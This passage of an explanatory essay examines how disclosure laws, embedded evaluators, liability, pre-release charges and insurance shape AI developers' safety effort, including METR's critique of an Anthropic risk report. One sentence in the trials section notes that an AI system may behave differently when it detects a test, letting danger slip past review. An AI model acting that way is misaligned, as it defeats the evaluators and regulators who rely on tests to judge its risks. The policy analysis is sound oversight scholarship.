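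Outsiders will rarely learn whether a paused training run would have caused harm. A law requiring developers to announce every pause immediately could therefore discourage pauses. Revealing these decisions later, or showing them to an expert who can also examine the warnings behind them, might be better. But the experts in Prat's model don't choose how hard to work, so the model gives no reason to keep the amount of safety work secret.

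### The cost of knowing too much

Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, gives another reason to limit what an employer knows about a worker. An employer who knows a worker is able may forgive a failure, and a worker who expects forgiveness has less reason to make an effort.

Suppose a hospital buys AI from a developer whose skill at safety is unknown to everyone, including the developer. Safety effort cuts the chance of a serious failure this year from 30% to 10% if the developer is skilled, and from 50% to 30% if it is not. Half of all developers are skilled, and next year's contract is worth $100 million.

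If the hospital sees only results, it will replace the developer after a failure, because the chance that the developer is skilled will have fallen to 25%. Effort makes a failure 20 percentage points less likely, so it is worth $20 million to the developer. Now suppose an auditor will tell the hospital at the end of the year whether the developer is skilled. The hospital will then keep the developer if it is skilled and replace it if it is not, whatever the year's results, so the developer gains nothing from effort.

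If effort costs less than $20 million, the audit therefore raises the chance of a failure this year from 20% to 40%, but it also raises the chance that the hospital has a skilled developer next year from 55% to 75%. The hospital could promise to end the contract after any failure, but it would be tempted to break that promise to keep a skilled developer. A regulator with fixed legal penalties can more easily commit to punishing failures, so it can know more about a developer than a customer can without weakening the developer's incentive to make an effort.

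### What current measures reveal

Several American laws and voluntary agreements now require or promise disclosure by frontier developers.

| Measure | What it reveals | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Planned effort, through published safety frameworks; serious incidents, which developers report to the state within 15 days | Ability and most of the effort actually made |
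| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Planned effort, through published frameworks; serious incidents, which developers report within 72 hours | Ability and most of the effort actually made |
| Illinois's SB 315, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Effort, as far as auditors can check it | How much harm the effort prevents |
| White House Accord, with outside auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Effort, through checks on internal controls | Anything the eventual standards leave out |
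| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Ability, effort and outcomes to the evaluators; their conclusions to the public | Evidence that Anthropic redacts |

Under SB 53, California will publish only anonymised summaries of incidents, so investors will not learn from them which developer was responsible. Regulators can still respond, but the reports will have little effect on a developer's reputation. The law also protects whistleblowers, who may be better placed than investors to notice that a company has skipped a test.

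A framework shows what a developer has promised, but a law that punishes broken promises gives the developer a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz reports that Calvin accused Anthropic of creating a "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its voluntary safety policy and has no binding provisions on models Anthropic uses internally.

Penalties may also be too small to matter. The RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue, so the fine alone gives developers little reason to report an incident they would rather hide.

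On 3 December, the White House said that the six companies in its accord had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. Until then, auditors will have no common standard to apply, and a company could choose an auditor who asks few difficult questions.

### METR's review of a risk report

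METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows what an outsider with extra access can find. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

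METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found this evidence inadequate. The lowest answer employees could choose was a chance below 50%, so the survey would have given the same result whether all 16 thought the chance was 40% or zero. The survey also described the relevant abilities as ones "we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged employees to choose the lowest answer.

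Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked them to clarify, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a "no" and published an updated review that assumed Anthropic would correct the mistake.

METR found gaps in the argument as well as in the survey. An AI system that ran every experiment could greatly speed up research even if people still chose its direction, so ruling out full automation was not enough to rule out the danger. METR also wanted Anthropic to argue for treating AI research as an early warning for dangerous research in other fields, though it thought this was probably right.

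METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field. With only Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic's evidence was weak but its conclusion was right, so an outsider who judged the company by outcomes alone would have noticed nothing wrong.

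The review also shows how dependent an outsider can be on the company. METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it did not, and it made no redactions. By the time the review appeared on 8 May, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review did not cover.

METR later examined Anthropic's next risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

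### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can redact certain narrow kinds of information. METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have less access, and some need Anthropic's approval to publish.

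Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or is commercially sensitive. Embedded evaluators can examine the unpublished evidence and publish a judgment. They could also ease the problem in Prat's model, because they can see the warning that led to a pause, while the public might see only the pause.

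Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the way regulators station examiners inside large banks, while admitting that the comparison is imperfect. Banks do not choose their examiners, but NDTV notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators. Reuters had also reported that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

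Evaluators have career concerns too. An evaluator that expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to be lenient, and outsiders would struggle to detect that leniency. METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, but it uses access and computing credits that AI companies provide.

Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, although no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

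Redactions mean the public must still take some conclusions on trust. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company had made METR's study of Anthropic's research speed harder to check by redacting parts of it. Trusting METR is still easier than trusting Anthropic alone, because METR does not profit when Anthropic looks safe.

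### Making developers pay for harm

Governments could instead make developers pay for the harm they cause. A court or tax authority would then need to observe the harm, but not the developer's ability or effort.

However, the payment may have to exceed the harm if it is also to offset the reward for looking capable. In the budget example, safety spending is 0.40 when φ is 0.5, and doubling the developer's losses from incidents would bring it back to 0.80. If φ were 0.8, the losses would have to be 2.6 times as large. A court could set the right payment only if it knew how strongly investors react to benchmark scores.

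Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, identify a different problem, which arises even without concern for reputation. In their model, charging a developer for the damage its AI does to others leads to the best outcome for society if everyone agrees about the risks, but not if the developer is more optimistic than society.

Suppose a developer can earn $190 million by releasing a model, and this is also the model's full value to customers. If the model is dangerous, it will cause $900 million of harm to others and $100 million to the developer. Society thinks there is a 20% chance of this, so it expects $200 million of harm and would rather the developer did not release the model. The developer thinks the chance is 5%. Even if it must pay for all the damage, it expects to lose only $50 million, so it releases the model.

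The government could instead charge the developer before release, using society's estimate of the risk. The expected harm to others is $180 million. If the government charges that amount, the developer still releases the model, because it expects only $5 million of harm to itself and so faces a total expected cost of $185 million. The charge would have to be $195 million for the developer to face the full $200 million.

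A developer that shared society's view would already expect $20 million of harm to itself, so the right charge for it would be $180 million. If the government based the charge on what developers said they believed, an optimistic developer could save $15 million by pretending to be worried.

When the government knows that a full release would be harmful, it can avoid this problem by taking all of the revenue, which amounts to a ban. Trials are harder to tax correctly, because a small trial may be worthwhile even when a full release is not. In the model, a trial with x users reveals the risks with probability

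(x/κ)^α

where κ is the number of users needed to be certain of an answer, and α determines how quickly the chance rises with more users. If α is 0.5, a trial with a quarter of κ has a 50% chance of revealing the risks.

An optimistic developer expects good news from a trial, so it overvalues running one. If α is 0.5 and the developer puts the ratio of a trial's benefits to its costs at twice society's estimate, it will choose a trial four times as large as society would, unless it reaches κ first. A single tax rate cannot correct this precisely, because the right rate depends on what each developer privately believes.

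Guerreiro and his co-authors therefore recommend limiting the number of users in the trial, then approving or withdrawing the model based on the results. The regulator can do this without knowing what the developer believes. This approach also works when a developer cannot pay for all the damage it might cause. Charging for actual damage fails in that case, even if everyone agrees about the risks.

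Their conclusion depends on regulators judging the risks better than developers do. In September 2026, however, Amodei warned of catastrophe and Trump dismissed the warning. If the developer is rightly more worried than the regulator, regulatory approval offers little protection, but having to pay for damage still gives the developer a reason to hold back.

The model also assumes that there is only one developer, so there is no race, and that everyone sees the trial results. A developer that can hide bad results could defeat the approval process. Even an honest trial may miss a danger if it is very rare, or if the AI system behaves differently when it detects a test.

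### What insurers can and cannot observe

If the law required developers to insure against harm to others, they would pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of their own. In the example above, an insurer that shared society's view would charge about $180 million before the release, even though the developer was more optimistic.

But insurance can also make developers less careful. Suppose an accident would cost a developer $1 billion, and $5 million of safety work would make it 0.7 percentage points less likely. An uninsured developer expects to save $7 million and does the work. If insurance covers 80% of the loss, the developer expects to save only $1.4 million and skips the work. The work would save the insurer an expected $5.6 million, so the insurer could offer a $4 million premium discount to make it worthwhile for the developer, but only if it can check that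 the work was done.

Trout notes that insurers often find it harder to assess how careful a company is than how much of a risky activity it does. For example, an insurer could count an AI system's users fairly easily but would struggle to tell whether staff had properly investigated a worrying test result.

Insurers can monitor their customers, make them bear part of each loss, or refuse to cover those that do not follow safety rules. They can also investigate after an accident and refuse to pay if the developer broke the terms of its policy, which gives developers a reason to do some safety work that the insurer cannot see at the time. But Trout cites cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged companies to hide information and treat safety as a formality.

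Severe AI accidents are rare, which makes these problems worse because insurers cannot set accurate premiums from past claims. Trout proposes legally requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Developers would not be allowed to use an insurer that they own alone. Members of a mutual would share the cost of one another's accidents, so each would have a financial reason to want the others inspected.
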